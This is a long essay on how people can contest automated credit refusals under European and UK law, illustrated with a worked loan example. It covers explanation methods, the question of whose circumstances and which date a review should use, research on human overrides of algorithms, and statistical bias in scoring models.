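The bank could tell the loan applicant that it used a credit file with an unpaid bill of 900 euros and a short credit history, that the score was 0.64, and that without the bill it would have been 0.68, still short of 0.70. The applicant would immediately learn about the bill. It would be harder to notice that the model didn't consider their job contract, because an explanation of how the model used its inputs won't include information it never received. The applicant can notice the omission only if the bank lists the data it used and employment isn't on the list.

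Companies had often refused such requests by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. Under the ruling, a company that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves trade secrets.

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, on which CK relied, the person has to ask for an explanation. The bank then has up to a month to provide it, and up to another month to respond once the applicant uses it to object. Extensions could make this much longer, and by then a house or a car may have gone to another buyer. The UK's Article 22C avoids the first wait by making information a safeguard in its own right. According to the ICO's draft guidance, the person needs to know what influenced their own case, so a general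 privacy notice about how the system works isn't enough. For a loan, this information might include the data, the period they covered and the risk factors the system identified. When it gives the decision, the organisation should also explain how to object. The regulator argues that people who know the reasons write more relevant objections.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies through national law from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers further rights. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can request human intervention, a clear explanation, a chance to express a point of view and a review of both the assessment and the decision. As SmarterArticles notes, automated processing only has to be "involved". A bank can therefore no longer avoid these duties by having a loan officer look at the score before refusing the loan.

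The usefulness of these rights depends on the explanations companies produce. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed several common types of explanation to specialists in data protection law and AI. The researchers trained a model on German credit data to refuse loans to applicants with a risk score of 0.5 or more, then explained individual refusals using different methods. SHAP gives each input a number for how far it pushed the score up or down, and DiCE shows similar applicants who would have got the loan. LORE states a rule that led to the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval.

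The researchers contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed the questionnaire in the role of the bank's in-house legal consultant. The researchers also held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers couldn't identify any one method as complying with the GDPR. Whether an explanation seemed compliant depended closely on whether it would help people exercise their rights, which matches the Court's approach.

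Each expert saw one customer whom the model had rightly classified as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly classified. Their answers for the two cases differed so little that the researchers combined them. With only nine participants, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an explanation of how a model reached its result may not reveal whether the result was right. The poor ratings also apply only to the charts, tables and rules in the study, and a letter in plain language might have been rated higher.

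### Who decided, and who holds the file

A refused applicant also has to know whom to ask, which is less obvious when one company takes the application and another makes the decision. Poste Italiane, Italy's postal company, offers BancoPosta loans with Deutsche Bank as the lender. The bank refused a loan to a Poste employee, who complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, in January 2024. *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026) reports her allegation that the bank had entered her net income and existing financial commitments on a platform that Poste staff handling loan applications could read. In its privacy notice, the bank had promised to send Poste only the outcome of the credit check.

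On 7 October 2026 the Garante fined Poste 48,000 euros and Deutsche Bank 33,000. In their contracts, each company had described the other as processing data on its behalf, but the Garante found that they were separate controllers. Poste collected applications and picked a suitable product, while the bank assessed creditworthiness and took the final decision. Each company's privacy notice should have made the other's role clear. Poste defended its short notice by citing "privacy fatigue". The Garante rejected this because the need for brevity doesn't justify leaving out essential information, according to its official summary, which appears in imgpress' *Prestiti BancoPosta sanzione di 48mila euro a Poste Italiane* (2026).

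Kerry Thornhill, who read both decisions, explains what this means for someone who wants to object. According to the bank's account, as described in Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds*, the applicant gets only the final result, through Poste, and never sees the credit analysis. The bank can use a free-text field to give Poste a reason for the refusal, which Poste can pass on. The employee at the counter can therefore relay an objection but can't change the decision. The bank can change it, but doesn't deal with the applicant directly. If the privacy notice names only Poste, the applicant will probably write to the wrong company.

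The two decisions establish that the notice must identify both companies, which gives a refused applicant an address to write to, but they don't go as far as a right to a review. The Garante didn't find that the refusal was automated, and it didn't discuss Article 22 or the right of access in Article 15. It also didn't assess whether the applicant had received adequate reasons.

### Letters that are hard to consider

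A job contract is easy to consider because it is a new fact and anyone can see that it matters, but other letters are harder to consider.

Suppose the bank already knew about the applicant's one unpaid bill and six years of rent paid on time, and the applicant's letter argued only that the first shouldn't outweigh the second. The letter contains no new facts, but a fresh reviewer could accept its argument about how to weigh the known ones. An appeal form that accepts only new documents would exclude it. A letter saying that the applicant badly needs the money is different, because need doesn't make repayment more likely. A reviewer who reads it and gives it no weight for that reason has still considered it. The same plea would be central if a welfare office were reclaiming an overpayment under rules that let it waive the debt in cases of hardship. Whether a point is relevant depends on what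 the decision is supposed to take into account, not on whether the point is new.

Someone may also accept every figure in the file but object to the rule. Thornhill gives the hypothetical example of a limit on existing financial commitments. A refused borrower might agree that they exceed the limit but dispute the limit itself. It would be odd if the reviewer could rewrite the bank's lending policy, so they may seem to have nothing to consider.

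The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, faced a similar problem in *British Oxygen* (1970). The Board of Trade gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The court allowed the Board to have such a rule, and even to apply it almost without exception, provided it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

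British Oxygen lost its case, but the principle is useful for reviews. A cut-off of 0.70 exists to avoid lending to people who won't repay, and a reviewer can ask whether refusing an applicant with a score of 0.68 and a secure job serves that purpose. If the applicant complains that 0.70 is too high for everyone, the reviewer should say that they can't decide this and pass the complaint to someone who can. An objection that the rule is unlawful needs a different response, because a bank's policy doesn't entitle it to keep applying a discriminatory rule.

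The most common difficulty is probably a badly written letter. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City had to do more than let welfare recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments. The Court reasoned that most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't get professional help, and that they couldn't adjust a letter, as they could a conversation, to what the decision-maker seemed to find important. It said the opportunity to be heard must be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard".

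The ICO's draft guidance also lists people's characteristics and needs among the things an organisation should consider when deciding how to let them make representations. A bank could take objections by phone or accept them from a relative or debt adviser. The reviewer then needs to follow up on unclear objections. "This is not right I pay my bills" is poorly written, but it disputes the unpaid bill, and a reviewer who calls to ask which bills the applicant means will soon find the error. A reviewer who waits for a good argument will tend to reward good writers. Applicants can now have a chatbot write the letter, which removes some of this disadvantage for those who use one and makes polished prose an even poorer guide to the strength of a case.

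### Rejecting a point after considering it

A reviewer can consider everything in a letter and still refuse the loan. To reject a point properly, the reviewer must first understand it, then decide that it is untrue, irrelevant or outweighed by something else. For example, the job contract might belong to a different person with the same name, or it might be genuine but the salary too low to cover the repayments. An applicant can respond to either reason, for example by asking for a smaller loan if the salary is too low.

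Compare two replies:

- "We have carefully considered your comments and our decision remains unchanged."
- "We accept that you have a permanent job. After rent and your other commitments, your salary leaves 310 euros a month, and the repayments would be 420."

The bank could send the first reply to anyone. Unless the writer of the second made it up, they must have read the contract and done a calculation, and the applicant can check the figures.

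A reviewer can't reasonably answer every sentence in a long letter. The European Court of Human Rights set a workable standard for courts in *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994). A landlord wanted to end the lease of a man who had installed a gaming machine in his bar. The tenant argued, among other things, that the landlord had sued too late. An appeal court ruled for the landlord without mentioning the time limit. The European Court accepted that judges needn't answer every argument in detail, but held that this one required a specific and express reply because it would have decided the case if it was correct.

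This case law applies to courts and doesn't bind banks, but the distinction is useful for them too. The reviewer should expressly address the contract because it could change the outcome, but doesn't need to address the applicant's remark that the website was confusing, which couldn't affect the decision.

It is unclear whether the GDPR requires a bank to answer an applicant's main objection when a human reviewer confirms a refusal. Article 12 requires the bank to tell the applicant what action it has taken on the request, and a one-line confirmation of the refusal might be enough. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment", but "such assessment" could mean either the scoring or the human review. The better reading is probably that contesting a decision includes getting an answer to one's main objection, because an applicant who doesn't know why the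 objection failed can't sensibly take it to a regulator or a court. Specific reasons also help outsiders check that a review took place.

### Being heard and feeling heard

Being heard can make people feel more fairly treated even when what they say can't change the decision, so a bank that wanted only to produce that feeling could skip most of this effort. In an experiment published in 1990 by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a goal for a task. Some students gave their opinion before the goal was fixed, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some had no say. Those who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, but those who spoke afterwards still gave higher ratings than those who never spoke. A sense of control over the goal explained part of the benefit of speaking, but not all of it.

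One explanation is that people see being heard as a sign of respect, whatever the outcome. The effect might be smaller for someone refused a loan, who has much more to lose than someone given a target in a laboratory task. In Tom Tyler's 1987 study of Chicago residents who had dealt with the police or the courts, speaking without influencing the outcome made a procedure seem fairer only to people who believed that the authority had considered what they said.

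Research on algorithmic decisions has found a similar wish to take part. Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between hypothetical review processes that differed in who did the review, how they conducted it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result. They thought a human review with participation was the fairest, partly because it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome and because the reviewer could fully understand their situation. The study predates the widespread use of chatbots, which may since have changed how people feel about a machine reading their objections.

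Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested a loan scenario on 267 people in 2023. A chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. They found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. This seems to conflict with the preference for humans in the 2022 study, but the questions were different. People choosing how their case is reviewed may care a great deal about having a human do it, yet get little reassurance from hearing that a human supervises the system.

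In a 2025 study, Yurrita and colleagues examined which human decision-makers people trust when public authorities use algorithms to enforce rules. They first interviewed 21 people, who paid attention to who made the decision, what kind of model was involved and where its data came from. They then varied all three in an experiment with 223 participants. Only the decision-maker's profile affected how able, benevolent and honest the decision-maker seemed, and its effects on perceived ability and honesty in turn affected perceived fairness.

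The studies are good evidence of what people want, and they give organisations a reason to offer explanations and a real chance to take part. But they measure people's impressions, mostly of imaginary cases, and applicants' impressions of a review depend on the parts they can see.

Suppose the bank has two reviewers. One phones applicants, lets them talk for 15 minutes, sounds sympathetic and then confirms every refusal without opening the file. The other never calls, but reads each letter and contract, redoes the calculation, approves some of the loans and sends the other applicants a curt note. Among applicants who are refused again, the first reviewer could easily get better satisfaction scores. The first reviewer's applicants would believe that somebody had considered their views, which is Tyler's condition, but they would be wrong. To find out whether the reviewer listened, the bank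 would have to check what the reviewer did with the point about the contract after the call.

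## Wrong data and new circumstances

The unpaid bill and the job contract are both reasons to reconsider the refusal, but only the bill is a mistake in the file. Freiesleben and colleagues explain the difference by comparing three decisions about the same person.

### Three decisions about one applicant

Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. A decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The applicant's true data are x, and p(x) is the real probability that someone with those data repays. The bank has only the data in its file, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂. The threshold τ is 0.70.

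| Decision | Formula | For the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The one that matches the truth | d* = y | Nobody knows yet |
| The one the correct data would warrant | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | The bank can only estimate p(x) |
| The one actually made | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | 0.64 is below 0.70, so the bank refuses |

(Our bank also lends at exactly 0.70, which makes no difference here.)

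The bank's threshold for approving a loan reflects how much risk it accepts. With any threshold, the bank will approve some people who default and refuse some who would have repaid, so a refusal can be justified by the data even when the applicant would have repaid. An extreme example is an applicant with terrible finances who would have repaid everything after winning the lottery, which no reviewer could have predicted.

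The applicant's three complaints concern different parts of the formulas. The bill makes x̃ differ from x. The model's underestimate for short credit histories makes p̂ differ from p. The contract isn't part of x, so the bank would miss it even if its file and model had no errors.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three grounds for reversing a decision, which roughly match these complaints. The grounds are conflicts between equally good models, which cast doubt on p̂; incorrect values, which affect x̃; and overruling evidence, which adds facts from outside x.

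Correcting the bill gives a 0.68 chance of repayment, which is below the 0.70 threshold, so the bank would still refuse the loan. Suppose the reviewer then reads the contract and estimates the chance at 0.80. That is above the threshold, so the contract is overruling evidence and the bank should lend.

Both figures can be right. In a hypothetical group of 100 past applicants who scored 0.68, 68 repaid. Of the 40 who had new permanent jobs, 32 repaid, a rate of 0.80. Of the other 60, 36 repaid, a rate of 0.60. The model was accurate for the 100 people as a whole, but it couldn't distinguish the two groups.

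In practice, the bank won't have these records, and 0.80 is the reviewer's estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues admit this is the weak point of overruling evidence. The applicant has to explain why the new fact raises their chances enough, and the result is often a negotiation. But our applicant needs only another 0.02, so the reviewer's estimate could be quite inaccurate and approving the loan could still be right. The same contract would have to raise the chances of someone who scored 0.30 by much more.

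Their proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes also needs a correction, because it holds when the threshold is 0.5 but not in general. Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.70 and 100 applicants score 0.72. The bank lends to all of them and makes 28 bad loans. If new evidence splits them into 50 people at 0.80 and 50 at 0.64, the bank lends only to the first 50. It then makes 10 bad loans but turns away 32 people who would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 28 to 42. The bank is still better off by its own standards, because a threshold of 0.70 implies that one bad loan costs as much as losing two and a third good customers. The argument for considering all the evidence therefore still holds if mistakes are weighted by their cost.

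### What explanations can prove

An applicant might hope to find the mistake by studying an explanation of the refusal. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the data that would have reversed the result. For similar cases, the LIME method estimates whether each input pushed the score up or down, and the Anchors method looks for a rule that almost guarantees the result. If the explanation conflicts with common sense, the model seems to have made an error.

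Freiesleben and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in a model they trained on German credit data. It refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 marks, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make a loan safer, so one of the two decisions is probably wrong. It could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right.

They give a counterexample for each of the three methods. In a slightly simplified version of one, x is a single number equal to the true chance of repayment, the threshold is 0.5, and a faulty model doubles x whenever it is below 0.5. Someone at 0.20 gets a score of 0.40 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The objection that two such similar people should get the same decision is common sense, and it is correct. But the bank should have refused both, so the person at 0.20 has found a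 real error and still has no claim to a loan.

These explanations can therefore show that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but not that the applicant's own refusal is wrong. Since most models make errors somewhere, such an error is a weak reason to reverse the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues would prefer to let people see their data, test corrected values in the model, find out how much comparable models disagree, and submit facts the model left out.

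### Old facts, later facts and facts without a category

New circumstances differ in when they arose and in how easily a system could have recorded them.

The job contract existed when the bank made its decision, but nobody recorded it. If many applicants bring up new contracts, the bank should probably add a field for them.

Other facts arise after the refusal. Two weeks later, the applicant might make the last payment on a car and have 200 euros more each month, or the new employer might go bankrupt.

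Some facts, old or new, also fit no category. Suppose another applicant missed three payments two years ago while unconscious in hospital. The entries in the file are correct, but they don't mean what missed payments usually mean. The bank probably has data on too few similar people to estimate the effect, and it wouldn't make sense for a developer to add a field for it. The reviewer therefore has to reason about what caused the missed payments and whether it is likely to happen again.

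### Which date should the reviewer use?

If a reviewer decides in June about a refusal made in April, the facts may have changed in between. The GDPR doesn't specify whether the reviewer should use the facts as they were in April or as they are in June.

Whether a reviewer should use the facts at the time of the original decision or at the time of the review should depend on what the decision is about. A loan decision is about future repayments, so a reviewer looking in June at a decision made in April should use the facts in June. An applicant who has become a safe borrower since April shouldn't be refused because of their earlier circumstances, and lending to someone who has lost their job since then would be reckless. Whether a student cheated in an exam is a question about the past, so the student's honest work in later exams doesn't change the answer.

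Approving the loan because of something that happened in May doesn't mean the April refusal was wrong. The bank should record whether the reviewer approved the loan because of new circumstances or a mistake in April, since a mistake may have affected other customers as well.

### The benefit tribunals' rule

In British benefit appeals, a tribunal must ignore "any circumstances not obtaining at the time" of the decision under appeal, under section 12(8)(b) of the Social Security Act 1998. Section 2 of the Act allows a computer to make benefit decisions, so the rule can apply to automated refusals too.

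Suppose the department refuses someone a disability benefit in March because they can walk well enough. Their condition gets much worse in May, and the tribunal hears the appeal in September. The judge may see that the person can barely stand, but must still decide whether they qualified in March.

The tribunal can consider only the circumstances at the time of the decision, but it doesn't have to defer to the department. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the benefit tribunals on points of law, has explained that a rehearing requires the tribunal to make its own fresh judgement about those circumstances.

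The rule can also help the claimant. In *MU v SSWP (PIP)* (2025), the department refused a woman Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in May 2022. A tribunal found that she did qualify, but ended the award in December 2022 because she had received no formal support since then. The Upper Tribunal set this decision aside because the tribunal couldn't use a later improvement to shorten the award. The department would have had to use a separate procedure for changes of circumstances. If reviewers are allowed to consider later facts, they can also use them against the person who asked for the review.

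The rule restricts which circumstances a tribunal can consider, but it doesn't exclude all evidence written after the decision. *PT v SSD (WP)* (2026) concerned a former Royal Marine's war pension, under another statute with identical wording. A tribunal had disregarded a psychiatrist's letter written about six weeks after the decision and a second psychiatrist's report from almost a year after it. The Upper Tribunal held that this was a mistake, because the rule depends on the time the evidence describes. The letter took a different view of symptoms the man already had. Earlier psychiatrists had seen his ability to keep a job as a sign of milder illness, while this one thought he was working to cope. The tribunal could consider the letter as far as it described his condition at the time of the decision. It couldn't consider the parts of the report about problems that began in 2021, after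 he had stopped working.

By the same reasoning, if our applicant's employer writes a letter today confirming a contract signed before the refusal, the letter is new evidence of an old circumstance. Even a reviewer who may consider only the circumstances at the time of the refusal should read it.

It can be hard to tell wrong data from new circumstances. In another case that reached the Upper Tribunal, a claimant had an epileptic seizure after the department's decision, and the lower tribunal held that this didn't affect the assessment of risk at the time. A judge gave permission to appeal. The seizure happened later, but it may have been evidence of a risk that already existed. A useful test is whether the event changed the person's situation or revealed what it already was.

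### Making a new application instead

The benefit rule is less harsh than it looks because a claimant whose condition gets worse can claim again. According to a decision published by Rightsnet, a welfare rights website, section 12(8)(b) has to be read with section 8 of the Act. Under section 8, a claim ends when the department decides it, and the person can't receive the benefit because of later circumstances without making another claim. The claimant in *MU* made a new claim on 16 January 2024, so her appeal concerned only the period from October 2021 to 15 January 2024. That was still more than two years of possible payments, which the new claim did not cover.

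A bank could likewise tell the applicant to apply again. That may be quicker than a review if the model can use the later fact, such as a paid-off car loan. Reapplying doesn't work for the contract or the hospital stay, because the same model would miss them again.

The bank's reviewer is also in a different position from a tribunal. An Upper Tribunal decision on BAILII, a free database of judgments, describes a claimant who had recovered from an operation by the time of the appeal. The tribunal had no power to take the recovery into account, but the department could have responded to the appeal letter by restoring the benefit for the period of illness and ending it again because of the recovery. Like the department, a reviewer under Article 22(3) acts for the organisation that makes the decisions. A reviewer who can approve a new loan has little reason to ignore a new fact and send the applicant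 back to the website.

### The duty to find out

So far, the applicant has supplied all the new facts. But people often don't know what matters, and a reviewer may have to ask.

The leading British case is *Tameside*, which the House of Lords decided in 1976. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools, which select their pupils, with comprehensive schools. It then had to select pupils before the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to go ahead with the old plan. As Samiul Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the correct question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the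 teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he lost the case.

A benefits official who reviews an automated refusal has the same duty. If the claimant writes that their medication has changed but encloses no evidence, the official may need to ask for details before rejecting the point. But the duty isn't very demanding, and an official who doesn't make an obviously sensible phone call may still have acted lawfully. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that how far to inquire is mainly the authority's decision. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information.

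Courts expect authorities to do more to inform themselves in some situations. Huq cites *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal held that having the relevant information matters more when the authority has wider discretion. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a 2025 High Court case which suggests that the Home Secretary has a stricter duty to make inquiries when detaining migrants if there is initial evidence of severe mental illness.

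Samiul Huq (not Aziz Huq, who argued against a general right to a human decision) applies the duty to officials who make decisions with advice from AI. The safeguards in Article 22C don't cover those decisions if the human involvement is meaningful, so the older duty matters more. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it has to find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the existing standard is strict enough for this. Huq thinks it is, because an authority can't rationally rely heavily on a recommendation without knowing whether the system works.

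Huq's argument seems right for the authority as a whole, but expecting the same of each official would be unreasonable. An official with 30 files to get through can't test a machine learning model. The authority could test the model once and tell its officials where it is unreliable, for example for people with short work histories.

*Tameside* doesn't bind private banks. The closest equivalent in data protection law is the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires a controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. This obliges the bank to look into the 900-euro bill once the applicant disputes it, but probably not to look for a job contract that nobody has mentioned.

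### The broken-leg problem

A person may not use a new fact well, even when it is true and relevant. In the 1950s, the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. If the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person will ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare to be among the formula's inputs, easy to verify and almost certain to keep the professor at home.

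Few facts justify overruling a formula as clearly as a broken leg does. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed research on clinicians and concluded that those who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

It is easy to see why. Suppose a model is right about 80 people out of 100, and a reviewer reverses 10 of its predictions. If the reviewer picks those 10 at random, about eight were right and two were wrong, so the total falls from 80 to 74. To break even, the reviewer has to choose cases in which the model is wrong half the time, although it is wrong only a fifth of the time overall. (This counts all mistakes equally.)

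The stay in hospital is closer to Meehl's broken-leg example than the job contract is, because it removes most of the reason for counting the missed payments. Plenty of people have a job contract and some of them default, so the contract could reverse the decision only because the applicant was already close to the threshold.

### Do people improve on the model when they overrule it?

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The test contained useful information, since people hired after a firm introduced it stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter in these jobs because the median worker left after 99 days.

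The researchers then looked at what happened when managers went against the test. If a manager hired a yellow applicant while three green ones went without a job, that counted as three exceptions. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs. Across about 3,700 groups of applicants, the average was 22%. Among the 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. The researchers did not find that these workers were more productive, which could have made up for it. If the managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, they should have ended up with better workers.

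A weakness of the study is that its data don't include job offers. If all the green applicants turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the manager would seem to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to account for such refusals but couldn't observe them directly.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored defendants on their risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges often disagreed with it. A strict judge releases fewer people and may see less misconduct for that reason alone, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

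effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive number means the judge did worse. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges.

Overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that the study included only 62 judges, so this last group was about six people.

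Both groups of judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. They were more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

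Other studies are more mixed. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used a technical fault in a tool that scores calls to a child abuse hotline. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the fault had made its score wrong, which suggests that they noticed at least some of the errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova with the opposite result, in which people monitoring recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. Angelova and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which seeing an AI's predictions didn't improve radiologists' diagnoses on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

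Most people who overrule a decent model on their own initiative probably make its results worse. A minority improve them, apparently by using facts that the model doesn't have.

### Individual justice

In a paper on "algorithmic loops", the computer scientist Reuben Binns defends human judgement by appealing to individual justice, the idea that each case deserves an assessment on its own merits and not just by generalising from other cases. A scoring model can only generalise from people with similar data, so a human is needed to consider what is different about a particular applicant.

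If that is right, the bail study doesn't settle the matter, because an applicant could accept that reviewers make slightly more mistakes than the model and still object that nobody has looked at their situation.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's work suggests the reply that nobody can judge without generalising. A reviewer who thinks the contract makes repayment more likely is relying on what usually happens to people with permanent jobs. This is a good objection to the idea that human decisions treat people as individuals while automated ones treat them only as members of groups. It is a weaker objection to a more modest version of individual justice, in which applicants may raise any fact that sets them apart and the reviewer has to consider it. The reviewer still generalises, but is no longer limited to the generalisations that the developers chose in advance.

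Individual justice can also conflict with consistency. Suppose two applicants score 0.68 and have the same kind of contract, but only one writes to the bank. If the reviewer approves that person's loan, the bank has treated two equally good borrowers differently. This is a better reason to ask every refused applicant about their job than to ignore the one who wrote.

How much accuracy to give up for individual justice depends on the decision. Individual justice matters more when an authority accuses someone of fraud than when a bank predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, because an accusation is about what that particular person did. The loan applicant has a weaker claim to it, and would find it hard to defend a review process that regularly led to worse lending.

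### When the evidence comes from the applicant

That may not happen here, because the managers and judges in these studies chose for themselves when to overrule the model, often on an impression, rather than reviewing decisions at the request of the people affected. A reviewer who approves our applicant's loan relies on a document that the model never had and that anyone can check. Relevant information of that kind also seems to have helped the best bail judges.

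A judge can overrule an algorithm about any defendant, whereas a reviewer sees only people who object. If people with a wrong bill or a new job are more likely to object, the model will be wrong more often about objectors than about applicants in general, and a reviewer will need less skill to correct as many errors as they introduce.

But the applicant chooses what to send. They will enclose the job contract but not the letter about a second loan, so the reviewer should ask about other debts before settling on 0.80. A moving story can also sway a reviewer, as news of a violent arrest swayed the weaker judges. And applicants who are desperate for money will write too, whether or not the model was wrong about them.

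None of these studies measured reviews that the affected person had requested, so it is uncertain how far these differences outweigh the general tendency to find too many exceptions. A bank could partly find out by tracking the loans it approves on review. If reviewers give each of 100 borrowers an 80% chance of repaying and only 60 repay, the reviewers are too easily persuaded. The bank would learn much less about the people it refused a second time, because they never got a loan.

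## Correcting bias in one case and in many

In the letter, the applicant also argues that a short credit history doesn't make someone a bad risk. Suppose the file is correct and complete, leaving aside the unpaid bill and the job contract. The model understates the chance of repayment by 0.08 for people with short credit histories. The applicant's estimate of 0.64 should therefore have been 0.72, above the cut-off of 0.70, and the bank should have approved the loan.

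A reviewer who has only this file can't discover the error. Bias disadvantages a group systematically, and people can detect it only by comparing many cases. Even knowing whether the applicant later repaid a loan wouldn't help. If the model is right, 64 out of 100 people with this score repay, and if it is biased, 72 do, so a single repayment or default is consistent with both. A reviewer who followed 30 such applicants would expect about 19 to repay in the first case and about 22 in the second, a difference that chance alone often produces.

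Some discrimination is visible in a single file. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on a credit company's refusal to give a man credit for an online purchase. The company's scoring used sex, first language, age and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A reviewer could have found this by reading the list of inputs. The loan applicant's problem is harder to spot, because a bank may reasonably consider the length of a credit history and still give it the wrong weight.

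### A table of outcomes by group

The bank can find the error in its own records. For borrowers with scores of about 0.72, they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Credit history | Borrowers | Predicted to repay | Repaid | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2,000 | 1,440 | 1,440 | 0.72 |
| Short | 500 | 360 | 400 | 0.80 |

These people all got loans. The bank has no repayment records for applicants who scored 0.64, because it refused them. It therefore has to assume that the error is as large just below the cut-off as just above it. It could test this by lending to a random sample of people with short histories and scores in the 0.60s, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

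The figure of 0.08 is also uncertain. With 500 borrowers, the real error could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.045 to 0.115, and the applicant needs a correction of at least 0.06 to reach the cut-off. With only 50 borrowers, the range would be so wide that the model might not be biased at all, which makes small groups the hardest to protect this way.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes how such errors arise. Developers may train a model on an unrepresentative sample, or choose to predict something that puts one group at a disadvantage. For example, an employer that defines good employees as those who are rarely late will mark down people who can't afford to live near the office. Developers may also train a model on biased human decisions. In the 1980s a British medical school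 built a program to sort applications, modelled on its staff's earlier choices, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff had. The same staff, reviewing the program's rejections, would probably have confirmed many of them.

### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer can't compile these tables while answering a letter, so the organisation has to supply the error rates in advance. It should also tell reviewers which inputs act as proxies for characteristics the model doesn't contain. A postcode, for example, can stand in for ethnic origin. Young people and recent immigrants often have short credit histories, so a complaint about credit history may also be a complaint about age or origin.

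If it is, the refusal may be unlawful. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains that indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it. The organisation can defend the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. A bank can easily justify using credit histories, because they help predict repayment. It would struggle to justify an error of 0.08 that it knew about, because correcting the error would improve its predictions. But the person first has to show that the practice affects the group disproportionately, and Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that someone refused a loan on a website can't see whom else the bank refuses.

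The reviewer could also look at borrowers with the same income, debts and payment record as the applicant but a longer credit history. If people with short histories repaid just as often as these borrowers but got lower scores, the complaint is probably justified.

A model can also be accurate for both groups and still lead a bank to refuse a much larger share of the people in one group who would have repaid. Suppose the scores accurately give the probability of repayment. In group A, 80 out of 100 people score 0.80 and 20 score 0.60, while in group B, 20 score 0.80 and 80 score 0.60. The bank refuses everyone at 0.60. In group A, 76 people would have repaid and the bank refuses 12 of them, or 16%. In group B, 64 would have repaid and it refuses 48 of them, or 75%. Journalists who investigated the COMPAS reoffending scores in 2016 objected to a disparity of this kind. Black defendants were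 almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend.

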